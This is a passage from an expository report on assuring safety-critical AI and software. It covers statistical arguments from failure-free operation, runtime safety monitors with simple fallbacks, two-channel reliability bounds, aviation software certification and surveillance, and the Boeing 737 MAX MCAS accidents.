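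Suppose the dosing system has one fault, which makes one dose in 10,000 harmful, and p_fix is again 0.1. Every failure is an accident, so p_acc is 1. If the hospital stops using the system after each failure, the expected number of harmful doses is 10. If a national service giving 200,000 doses a day keeps using the system during a 30-day repair, the expected number rises by 600. On a pilot ward giving 20 doses a day, the same repair time adds an expected 0.06 harmful doses. Software released to everyone at once therefore needs either a very fast way to withdraw it or an already low failure rate.

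Finally, Bishop's bound limits total harm, which does little to protect the people who use the system first. In his avionics example, the accident rate starts at one in 10 million flight hours, a hundred times the target. A passenger who flew ten hours a year on these aircraft would run a yearly risk of one in a million, which HSE regards as broadly acceptable. But if the aircraft had 100 such components, the risk would be one in 10,000, which is HSE's upper limit for members of the public.

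Bishop expected this part of the argument to be controversial. In 2013 he wrote that safety standards and regulators did not accept such arguments, and that early users could face greater risk. He thought regulators might more readily accept the model as support for a primary argument, such as a claim that the critical parts of the software contain no faults. Under the model, an accident would still be unlikely even if that claim were wrong.

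One defence of the early risk is that approval does not remove it either, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers a regulator who is 99% sure that a new system fails catastrophically no more than once in a billion uses. In the remaining 1% of cases, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. The risk of catastrophic failure in the next use could then be as high as about 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the approved figure. A stricter claim would not help early users, because nearly all of their risk comes from the chance that the claim is wrong. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) made the same calculation for new airliners. If 90% of models have at most one accident in 10 million flights and 10% have one in 100, a passenger on a new model accepts a risk of up to about one in 1,000.

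These calculations show that approved systems also need monitoring, but they don't justify approving systems on weak evidence. If the regulator in the 2024 example were only 80% sure, the bound on early risk would be 20 times higher. Regulators may also be reluctant to state such numbers. In a talk, Strigini (2023) observed that people may accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, but are uneasy about being unsure of that probability.

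### How much a clean record should count

If an AI system is released on a small scale at first, it has fewer early users and fails fewer times while a fault is being repaired. This is the basis for letting monitoring partly replace showing that the system is safe. To decide how fast use may grow, the regulator needs to know how much confidence a record without failures adds.

Assessors can rarely justify all the starting beliefs that Bayesian reasoning requires. An assessor of the dosing system might have good grounds to be 80% confident that it gives at most one harmful dose in 10,000, but no firm view about the other 20%. Many sets of starting beliefs fit that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever of them gives the least confidence in the claim after the test, so the assessor does not have to invent the missing details.

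Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove which starting beliefs are the least favourable for this kind of claim. If no failures occur, those beliefs give an 80% probability to a rate of exactly one in 10,000 and a 20% probability to a rate just above one in 1,000. Of the rates that are too high, one just above the limit takes the longest to detect. By contrast, the ward would find out within days if the system gave one harmful dose in ten.

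The assessor starts 80% confident in the claim, which is odds of 4 to 1. Each dose without harm multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes about 1,730 such doses, or three months on a ward that gives 20 a day. The standard failure-free test, which assumes no prior confidence, would take 3,000. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence would need about 5,700, so a weak prior makes this method stricter than the standard test.

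This assessor can never justify claiming a rate below one in 10,000, however long the clean record, because nothing in the starting beliefs supports a lower rate. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the least favourable beliefs depend on the question, so an assessor who reuses those from one question to answer another can end up too optimistic.

### Confidence bootstrapping

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini apply conservative Bayesian inference to gradual deployment, an idea they first proposed in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021). They ask how likely the system is to get through a set amount of future use without a mishap. This question is more modest than whether the system meets a very low failure rate, and an assessor can answer it much sooner.

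In the simplest version, the assessor starts with some confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, in which case it will never cause a mishap. Otherwise, the worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but frequent enough to appear soon. The result then depends only on the prior confidence and the ratio of the future use the assessor wants to cover to past use. Bishop and colleagues calculate the prior confidence an assessor needs.

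| Future use, as a multiple of past mishap-free use | Prior confidence needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% |

Littlewood and Strigini found that nearly all the confidence that a system will run without failure over a long period has to exist before the trial. A failure-free trial adds much more to confidence about shorter periods.

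Bishop and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. The assessor is 80% confident that it causes no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, a rate close enough to zero for a short trial. One car drives for a month without a mishap. According to the table, the developer can then run three cars for the next month with at most a 10% chance of a mishap, and nine cars in the month after that. By then the cars have driven for 13 car-months in total, which supports another 39 car-months, or a little over four months for the nine cars.

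The method gives no such assurance for the first month, because there is no past use to extrapolate from. The chance of a mishap in that month could be as high as 20%, which is the assessor's entire initial doubt. Bootstrapping can therefore reduce the demonstration needed for wide use, but confidence in the first car's safety still depends entirely on evidence gathered before release.

A record without mishaps also covers a shorter period of future use if the fleet is growing. Bishop and colleagues describe a pilot with five vehicles in a restricted setting, such as a mine. After two years without a mishap, the record supports five times as much future use. That would last the same five vehicles ten years, but only about ten months if the company starts adding ten vehicles a month. If the company adds three a month for the first year and then ten, the period of assured use never falls below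 about 15 months. Use of software can grow far more abruptly. A year on the pilot ward produces 7,300 doses, and the national dosing service would deliver five times that number in less than four and a half hours.

A single mishap ends the calculation, because it proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when a system that meets a demanding target should almost never have a mishap. A large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have an accident, and the method does not yet cover that stage. They expect the method to be suitable for simple vehicles in controlled places throughout their life, but for cars on public roads only during early use.

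### When the record is incomplete or out of date

Two papers from August 2026 examine what happens when the operating record is less informative than it looks. Salako and Muhammad study a safety monitor in an automated car, which can err by failing to intervene when it should or by intervening when it need not. Many records count both kinds of error together. This makes no difference to the assessor's confidence as long as there are no errors.

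After a monitor makes one error, knowing which kind it was can greatly increase the number of error-free decisions an assessor needs to regain confidence in the monitor. In the paper's example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor makes at most about one error in nine billion decisions. The monitor then makes its first error after some 900 billion decisions. An assessor who knows which kind it was may need about 10 trillion more error-free decisions to regain the lost confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor with the less detailed record would calculate. If the assessor has no grounds for setting a minimum rate for each kind of error, no number of further error-free decisions is enough, because a good monitor might never make this kind of error, in which case a single one shows that the monitor is bad.

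A calculation that is conservative for the recorded data can therefore be too optimistic about the system. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every combination of errors that fits the record and using the lowest. Their figures are illustrative and depend on someone having correctly judged whether each decision was an error. They also show that doubts about independence can undermine the evidence from a long error-free record. If easy conditions tend to persist, even a poor monitor can go a long time without an error.

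In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an automated vehicle that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. Assessors often either count all the winter experience or discard it. The paper proposes counting part of it, based on how confident assessors are that summer is no more dangerous. In the example, that confidence is 90%, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then count as about 120 in summer. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

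Their paper leaves changes to the software itself for future work, but the observe-and-repair argument depends on those changes. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on the design of self-driving cars, holds that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier driving. Zhao and colleagues are less strict. They take the car that needed 69 million miles without a death to satisfy an assessor with strong prior confidence, and suppose that its developer releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, no further driving is needed. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The 170 million is more than the first version needed because the original grounds for confidence applied only to that version. A developer with 100 faults to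 repair would have to show 100 times that the new version is no worse than the old.

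## Monitors that can stop the system

If each new version of an AI casts doubt on the evidence about the old one, a developer has good reason to gather evidence about a part that does not change. In the dosing system, the ceiling stays the same whichever version of the AI is running. Engineers have long built systems in which a simple checker supervises a complex component and a simple fallback takes over when danger is near. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, describes such monitors as common in aircraft, railways and nuclear power plants. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Its fallback is a second controller that performs worse than the first but that engineers can verify.

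### One cycle in a monitored car

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) describes a version of this for AI. In each cycle, the system reads the sensors and commands the machinery, and a monitor chooses whether the AI or an older, conventional controller will control the next one.

Suppose an AI controls the speed of a car on a motorway, with plain emergency braking as the fallback. The car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and a lorry has broken down in its lane. Each cycle lasts a tenth of a second.

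The radar measures the distance to the lorry and the wheel sensors measure the speed. The monitor then checks whether the car is inside its safe region, which is the set of states from which the fallback can still prevent a crash. The check has to allow for the worst the AI could do before the next check. Suppose the worst is accelerating at 3 m/s², and the brakes then take 0.4 seconds to respond and slow the car at 6 m/s². The car would need about 92 metres to stop, so at 100 metres the AI keeps control for another cycle. If the AI holds the car's speed steady, it still has control at 97 and 94 metres. At 91 metres the monitor disconnects the AI and applies the brakes, and the car stops about four metres short of the lorry.

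The monitor can intervene without identifying why the AI failed to brake. Winther and Fredriksen point out that monitoring the state of the system gives the AI the most freedom, because the monitor intervenes only at the last possible moment. A monitor that checked each output instead would reject every output its rules did not allow for, including some that were better than the ones the rules allowed.

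Control can also return to the AI once it has recovered. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025), which applies the design to computer networks, warns that it can be hard to switch between the two controllers quickly and smoothly enough.

Where no separate safety system exists, Winther and Fredriksen require evidence for three claims. The monitor must detect trouble and hand over to the fallback before the system becomes unsafe. The fallback must be able to keep the system safe from then on. Neither the AI nor the monitor may cause the fallback to fail. In the car, the second claim depends on the road surface. On ice, the brakes might slow the car at only 1.5 m/s². It would then need 300 metres to stop, so a boundary of 92 metres would be too short. The third claim could be false even without a software fault, if the AI braked so often that the brakes overheated.

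The design also depends on how fast the situation can change. If a deer jumps out 20 metres ahead, the car is outside its safe region before the monitor can react.

### What can move to runtime

In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby (2007) asks how much of certification could happen after the design is finished. An airliner's shared computers may take their settings from a 50,000-line file, and there can be many such files. Testing them all is very difficult, but a program could check the one file the aircraft is about to load.

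Rushby extends the idea to behaviour. Suppose a minor function uses a critical resource and must follow a protocol to avoid leaving the resource in an inconsistent state. Engineers could prove before release that the function always follows the protocol, or they could generate a monitor from a description of the protocol and let it block any step that breaks the rules. Rushby suggests that runtime methods could even be more credible than a proof before release, because they can start from the present state, while the proof has to cover every state the system might reach.

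Only automated calculations can move in this way. Before release, someone still has to show that the descriptions match how the components behave, that the descriptions are consistent with one another, and that components behaving as described would be safe together.

Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, writes part of a safety case as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R.

If the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, the design S satisfies the requirement R. For the car, R might be that it does not hit the lorry, and one assumption is that the brakes can slow it at 6 m/s². Once engineers have written this assumption down, the car can check it during ordinary braking. If the assumption is broken, the argument for the car's safety no longer applies, even if the road ahead is clear and no crash is coming.

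A monitor cannot check every assumption. Near Perth in 2005, a Boeing 777's air data and motion unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart procedure assumed at most one was faulty. The autopilot then responded to nearly random inputs. Rushby thinks monitoring this assumption directly would not have been feasible, because there is often no way to tell which components are faulty.

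Monitors can also only enforce requirements that something bad never happens. They cannot enforce a requirement that something good eventually happens, because it could always still happen later. Adding a deadline often solves this. For example, a monitor can check that an aircraft's fuel pumps run at least once an hour.

Rushby says he is not arguing that runtime methods should replace assurance before deployment. In the 2008 paper, they are mainly for circumstances that nobody anticipated, such as major structural damage, because conventional methods already work well in those that designers did anticipate. Machine-learned perception is less dependable, since it can fail even in ordinary traffic.

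### Why a simple checker can justify a low failure rate

Engineers cannot normally multiply the failure probabilities of two software channels, because both may fail on the same difficult inputs. *Reasoning About the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that multiplication is valid if one channel is simple enough that it might have no dangerous faults.

The idea came from Sizewell B, the British nuclear plant. Its main protection system ran about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults. The requirement was therefore that it fail no more than once per 1,000 times the reactor needed to shut down. The plant also had a much simpler, hard-wired backup, and either system could shut down the reactor on its own.

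Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a given demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, which means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system fails only if both channels fail. B can fail only if it is imperfect, and Littlewood and Rushby assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability that the system fails is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect, which is

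p_A × p_B.

The two probabilities can be multiplied because imperfection is a property of B as a whole and is no more likely on a difficult demand. If both probabilities are known, A's failure on one demand therefore gives no further information about whether B is imperfect.

If A fails with probability 10⁻³ and the chance that B is imperfect is 10⁻², the bound is their product, 10⁻⁵. Testing can support the figure for A. The figure for B comes from analysing its small design, ideally with a mathematical proof, and Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible.

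In practice, assessors do not know either probability exactly, and a misunderstanding of the requirements could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for common causes, and suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and cautious value. This doubles the bound in the example to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. C also limits how much better channels can help. If p_A and p_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵.

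Littlewood and Povyakalo also study this kind of system in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (2013). Littlewood and Rushby sum up one of Littlewood and Povyakalo's results, which does not need C, as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that p_B is, can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. That leaves 15% doubt, which is large for a system that could kill many people.

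Even the figure of 10⁻⁵ combines two different cases. Common causes aside, there is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1% chance that B is imperfect and the system fails as often as once in 1,000 demands. If a manufacturer installs the same checker in a million cars, these cases do not average out across the fleet, because either every copy has the fault or none does.

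The observe-and-repair argument also doesn't work well for the checker. Littlewood and Rushby hold that a single fault found during the checker's final assessment invalidates the claim that it is perfect, and that developers must then replace the whole channel.

### A perfect checker can check the wrong thing

The same reasoning applies when one channel operates continuously and the other only monitors it, as in the car. The rate of undetected failures is at most the operating channel's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus an allowance for parts the two channels share, such as sensors. A monitor is perfect if it always enforces the property its designers chose. Two incidents on Airbus aircraft show why that choice matters.

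In February 2005, two engines of an A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could no longer send commands. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers were registered as failed, and they were not. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to prevent false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

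On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor worked as specified and made an emergency worse. It treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset a data connection. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

The second case also shows why false alarms need a separate analysis. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that a one in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect is good enough when it comes to catching failures. For false alarms, they suggest that the chance may have to be as low as one in a million unless the consequences are modest. A needless fuel warning to the pilots is a modest consequence, but needless emergency braking on a busy motorway may not be. Tests showing that the monitor rarely raises false alarms can relax this requirement.

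### Does the AI then need any assurance of its own?

Winther and Fredriksen argue that engineers can document the safety of a system that contains AI without assuring the AI itself. They reason that an AI constrained enough to assure will often be less capable, and that the constraint is unnecessary if conventional equipment keeps the system safe. The AI could even keep learning while in use, because the safety argument doesn't depend on its inner workings. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, take the same side and want policymakers to require or encourage external monitors and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses.

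The case for monitoring is strongest where an independent safety system already exists, as in a nuclear plant. Winther and Fredriksen would keep that system, add the AI to the ordinary controls, and have a monitor return control to the old controller when the AI performs badly. They regard the AI's mistakes as a reliability problem because they expect the safety system to handle any that the monitor misses.

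However, the safety system's failures matter more if it has to act more often. Suppose an emergency shutdown fails once in 10,000 demands. If the old controller caused one demand a year, the shutdown would fail about once in 10,000 years. If the AI caused one every day, it would fail about once in 27 years. Winther and Fredriksen rely on the monitor and the old controller to keep such demands rare, so the operator needs evidence that the monitor and controller do so.

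The two-channel bound is another way to measure the value of assurance of the AI. An assessor with no evidence about the AI must assume it could fail on every demand, so p_A is 1.

| Evidence about the AI | p_A | p_B | Bound on system failure per demand, with C = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest testing | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 1 in 50,000 |
| None | 1 | 10⁻² | 1 in 100 |
| None | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 9,000 |

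Without any evidence about the AI, even the best checker that Littlewood and Rushby consider credible gives a weaker result than an ordinary checker paired with a modestly tested AI. A modest amount of testing can supply that evidence, since 3,000 representative demands without a failure support a p_A of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. According to Littlewood and Rushby, aviation guidelines similarly suggest that a function needing Level A assurance, the highest of five levels, can combine a Level A monitor with a Level C operating channel. The complex operating channel then needs much less assurance, but it still needs some.

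### When the checker has to understand the scene

The dose ceiling and the stopping distance work because a few numbers define the danger and refusing a dose or braking is usually a safe response. Winther and Fredriksen believe that cars can get much of their safety from such simple functions. A cable under the road could keep a car in its lane, and radar or laser sensors with simple rules could prevent collisions. The cable might suit a mine or a bus route, but a car meant to go anywhere would need one under every road. Radar can measure the distance to an object, but it is hard to tell a child from a windblown box with simple rules. Winther and Fredriksen accept that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, and give autonomous driving as an example.

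A monitor that uses the AI's own perception shares the AI's mistakes. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that a self-driving car acts on a model of its surroundings built by machine learning, and argues that nobody can assure the accuracy of that model. If the model leaves out a pedestrian, even a flawless distance check will find the road clear. If the model does this once in 10,000 encounters, no improvement to the check can bring the monitor's failure rate below that.

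*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows machine learning in the monitor's sensor but not in its guards, which compare the sensor's readings with the permitted limits. The guards need more assurance than the sensor, and machine learning might make them unverifiable. Excluding it keeps the guards' logic simple, but the sensor's accuracy needs a separate argument.

The alternative is to use a second learned system to check the first. Nobody can plausibly claim that such a checker is perfect, so p_A × p_B no longer applies. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same pedestrian in one encounter in a million. But suppose all the misses happen in fog, which accounts for 1% of encounters, and each detector misses a tenth of the pedestrians there. Even if their misses within the fog are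 independent, both will miss the same pedestrian in one encounter in 10,000, 100 times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI-based checkers to be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. Developers would then have to demonstrate the reliability of a learned component, which the design was meant to avoid.

Some learned monitors have the narrower task of recognising unfamiliar inputs. They score how far a camera image differs from the training images and raise an alarm above some threshold. If such a detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar images, a camera that takes ten images a second will produce a false alarm every two seconds. To reduce this to one an hour, the developer would have to raise the threshold until the detector flags only one familiar image in 36,000, which usually lets more unfamiliar images pass. The developer can also test how many unfamiliar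 images the detector catches, but only using those that somebody thought to collect.

Rushby discusses a similar method for conventional software, in which a monitor compares the program's behaviour with its behaviour in testing. A difference may be an error or just a situation that nobody tested. Where an untested situation is more likely, Rushby suggests recording the difference instead of intervening. A detector that only records differences helps with field monitoring, because developers can see which situations need more testing, but it does not protect the person in front of the car.

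Checking is hardest where harm depends on meaning. For example, an AI might write instructions for patients leaving hospital. "Stop taking the tablets" is correct for one patient and could kill another, and no measurement of the sentence will show which patient it is safe for. A conventional program could compare the drug names with the prescription, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that conventional software can check some AI-generated solutions. However, they concede that for general office work by language models, even specifying a correct result is hard, and that harm can come from the system's capabilities as well as its mistakes.

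### Where the demonstration goes

The technical notes of 2020 describe monitors as a form of runtime certification, which moves assurance from development to operation. But much of the evidence is still needed in advance. Before the monitored car's first journey, someone has to show that 92 metres is the right boundary, that the radar detects stationary lorries and that the brakes will respond in time. This is far less work than showing that a neural network drives safely, and much of the evidence remains valid when the developer replaces the network. A regulator who accepts the design therefore still receives a demonstration before release, mainly of the monitor and its fallback.

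The operator can also count how often the monitor takes control, as the hospital could with the dose ceiling. If the count rises after an update to the AI, the car is relying more on its brakes, and the developer can withdraw the update while the brakes are still preventing accidents.

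## Aviation: approval first, surveillance afterwards

Civil aviation has long combined approval with monitoring. Bishop based the model of observing and repairing failures on aviation, so it is a good place to check whether the model's conditions hold in practice.

### How regulators approve airborne software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain in their 2025 paper on how AI assurance might go wrong, the FAA assesses software as part of a specific function on a specific aircraft, because the harm a fault can do depends on what the software controls. For example, a frozen screen can be an emergency if it displays the pilots' instruments, but is only a nuisance in the cabin entertainment system.

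For each function, engineers ask what would happen to the aircraft and the people aboard if the function stopped working or did the wrong thing. They call these effects failure conditions, and they place the worst one in one of five categories. The category determines how rare the failure has to be. It also determines the software's assurance level, which sets how many objectives the developer must meet from DO-178C, the 2011 version of the aviation software standard.

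| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: some injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slightly more work or discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
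| None | No limit | E | 0 |

Levels A and C differ more in how demanding their objectives are than in how many there are. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the left wheels and the right wheels are both on the ground. At Level C, tests must run every statement in the program, and one test with both sets of wheels down is enough. Level A also requires a test with only the left wheels down and another with only the right, to confirm that the program blocks reverse thrust. For 30 of the 71 Level A objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking. Developers must also connect the software's behaviour to written requirements and test each requirement. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes this documentation and testing as the foundation of software certification.

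The rates in the table apply to the whole function, including its hardware, not to the software alone. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes a warning in DO-178C that safety analysts cannot use a software level as they would a hardware failure rate.

American and European regulators disagree about whether a careful development process is enough for the most critical functions. According to Daniels and Tudor, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told a meeting that it would not accept such a process as the only protection against a common fault that disables all the flight controls. EASA has promoted, but does not require, separately written software as an additional protection. Daniels and Tudor object that EASA set out its position in a draft that it never formally issued, and that the research behind the draft does not support that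 position. The regulators were still trying to settle the disagreement in 2022.

### Surveillance after approval

Approval brings further duties, known as continued airworthiness. In the United States, a manufacturer must tell the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that certain kinds of failure have occurred, such as a loss of braking. Under European rules, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have 72 hours to report an occurrence that could pose a significant risk, and their employer has another 72 hours to pass the report to the authority. Independent investigators examine accidents and serious incidents.

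If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. The directive may require an inspection, a new part, different software or a change to the pilots' instructions, usually by a deadline. Nobody may legally fly an aircraft that does not comply. In an emergency, the FAA can make the directive effective as soon as operators receive it, and can also ground every aircraft of the type.

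Much of this depends on work done before the first passenger flight. Regulators can use the approved design to identify which aircraft are likely to share a fault, and airlines keep records of which version of each component they installed. Investigators can reconstruct a failure because regulations already required the aircraft to carry flight recorders.

### When past use counts as evidence

Operating experience can also help get software approved. DO-178C lets a developer offer the software's record in earlier use, called product service history, in place of some of the usual evidence. It sets no minimum number of hours. The developer has to show that it kept track of every version, that users reported problems reliably, that the earlier use was similar to the planned one, and that later changes have not undermined the record.

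Daniels and Tudor report strong lobbying from industry to go further and accept software that was not developed to any standard, provided it has enough service history. The organisations behind DO-178C have directed a committee to write guidance on service history, off-the-shelf software and open-source software.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, has a related route called "proven in use". The assessor analyses operating experience with one specific configuration of a component to show that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to the strictest, SIL 4. A non-binding annex gives the number of failure-free hours software needs to qualify for each level. Ladkin calculates less demanding figures.

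| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours in the annex, at 95% confidence | Ladkin's figure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 300 million |

The annex's figures, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, require enough hours to support the lowest failure rate in each band, while Ladkin's require only enough to support the highest. This difference can determine whether a system's record is sufficient. In one of Ladkin's examples, a company wants to run a SIL 3 function on an operating system with about 100 million hours of failure-free logs. That is over three times what Ladkin's figure requires, but only a third of what the annex requires.

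Ladkin's main objection is to using the method for operating systems at all, although the annex describes it as particularly appropriate for them. The calculation assumes that a system which has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in the next second, however long it has been running. An operating system that has just started is very unlikely to fail at once, since otherwise nobody could use it, but one that has gradually used up its memory may be seconds from a crash. The assessor could instead treat each run, from start-up to shutdown, as a single trial. The input to that trial would be everything the system received during the run, in order and with its timing, and hardly any such sequence ever occurs twice. The company would have to show that future use will have the same distribution of sequences as past use, and Ladkin sees no practical way to do that.

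Daniels and Tudor give simpler examples. If a program that cannot handle 29 February had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed on 29 February 2020. A million copies that run for an hour each accumulate a million hours, but provide no evidence about how the program behaves in its second hour. Earlier use that seems similar to the new use can also differ in an important way. Software that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket caused the loss of the first Ariane 5 in 1996, because the new rocket's flight path produced a value that the code could not handle.

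A change to the software, including a repair, also ends the record unless the developer can justify counting the earlier hours. Daniels and Tudor compare two programs. One has run for 10,000 hours without failing, and the other has failed ten times and had all ten faults repaired. Neither has a known fault, but Daniels and Tudor expect the second to fail again.

Operating history is more useful for protection functions that return to the same state after every use. Some nuclear protection systems, for example, respond to a short series of measurements and then reset. Ladkin accepts that each use of such a system can count as a separate trial, if somebody has noticed and recorded every failure.

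Daniels and Tudor want developers to prove software correct mathematically where practicable and support the proof with tests, instead of relying on operating history. Tudor's company sells a tool for this. But their evidence that the present approval process works is itself an operating record. They write that in nearly 30 years nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to DO-178B or DO-178C software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. This record is good evidence for a development method that many teams have used on many systems, but much weaker evidence about a neural network, because its developers do not derive its behaviour line by line from requirements.

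### The requirements were wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby found that modern aircraft accidents come from flawed requirements rather than failed verification, even though most verification is quite elementary work, such as code review, analysis and testing. They consider it much harder to validate the requirements, which means establishing that the requirements deal with every hazard.

In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw and two people died. According to Daniels and Tudor, one contributing factor was that its ground spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late, because the requirements allowed them to deploy only when both main landing-gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. There was a good reason for the rule, since reverse thrust in flight can destroy an aircraft, but it delayed deployment when one leg touched down well before the other. The Level A tests of the wheel rule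 described earlier would have confirmed that the program obeyed the rule, without revealing that the rule was dangerous.

Supporters of approval can point out that the part of development that DO-178C covers most closely has an excellent record, while supporters of monitoring can reply that experts approved the dangerous requirements and that flying the aircraft revealed the mistakes. But at Warsaw, two people died before the mistake was discovered. The record is also no reason to relax verification, which may be why coding faults have not caused accidents. If an AI developer cannot verify its system as thoroughly, coding faults could cause accidents in addition to those caused by bad requirements.

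### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a test case for the condition that people stop using a system while engineers repair it. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail about four times as far. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the wing's angle to the air.

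Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two categories below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract it. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without reproducing the false sensor reading, which would also have set off several alarms. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017.

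On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. The crew switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely, but their report did not mention that step or the continuous stall warning. The next morning, the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with a different crew, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesian investigators listed the incomplete report among the contributing factors. Even in an industry with strict reporting rules, the people who could have repaired the aircraft did not learn enough about the first failure.

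The monitoring system worked quickly after the crash. On 7 November, nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive with instructions for pilots on what to do if a false reading made the tail move. It did not change the software or mention MCAS by name.

On 3 December, the FAA estimated that if MCAS were not corrected, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, which it expected to reach 4,800 aircraft and fly for 30 to 45 years. The FAA decided that the MAX could keep flying with the new instructions while Boeing changed the software. The US House transportation committee made the estimate public a year later.

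A rough calculation shows why that decision could have seemed reasonable. Fifteen accidents in 30 to 45 years is one every two or three years. Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were in service that winter, about a twelfth of the expected fleet of 4,800. If the risk was proportional to fleet size, there would be one accident every 24 to 36 years, or about a 1% chance of an accident in the next three months. The chance would be somewhat higher if the calculation allowed for the years in which the fleet would be smaller than 4,800.

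On 10 March 2019, a MAX operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. A false reading had again activated MCAS. The pilots switched off the tail motor, as the directive instructed, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand.

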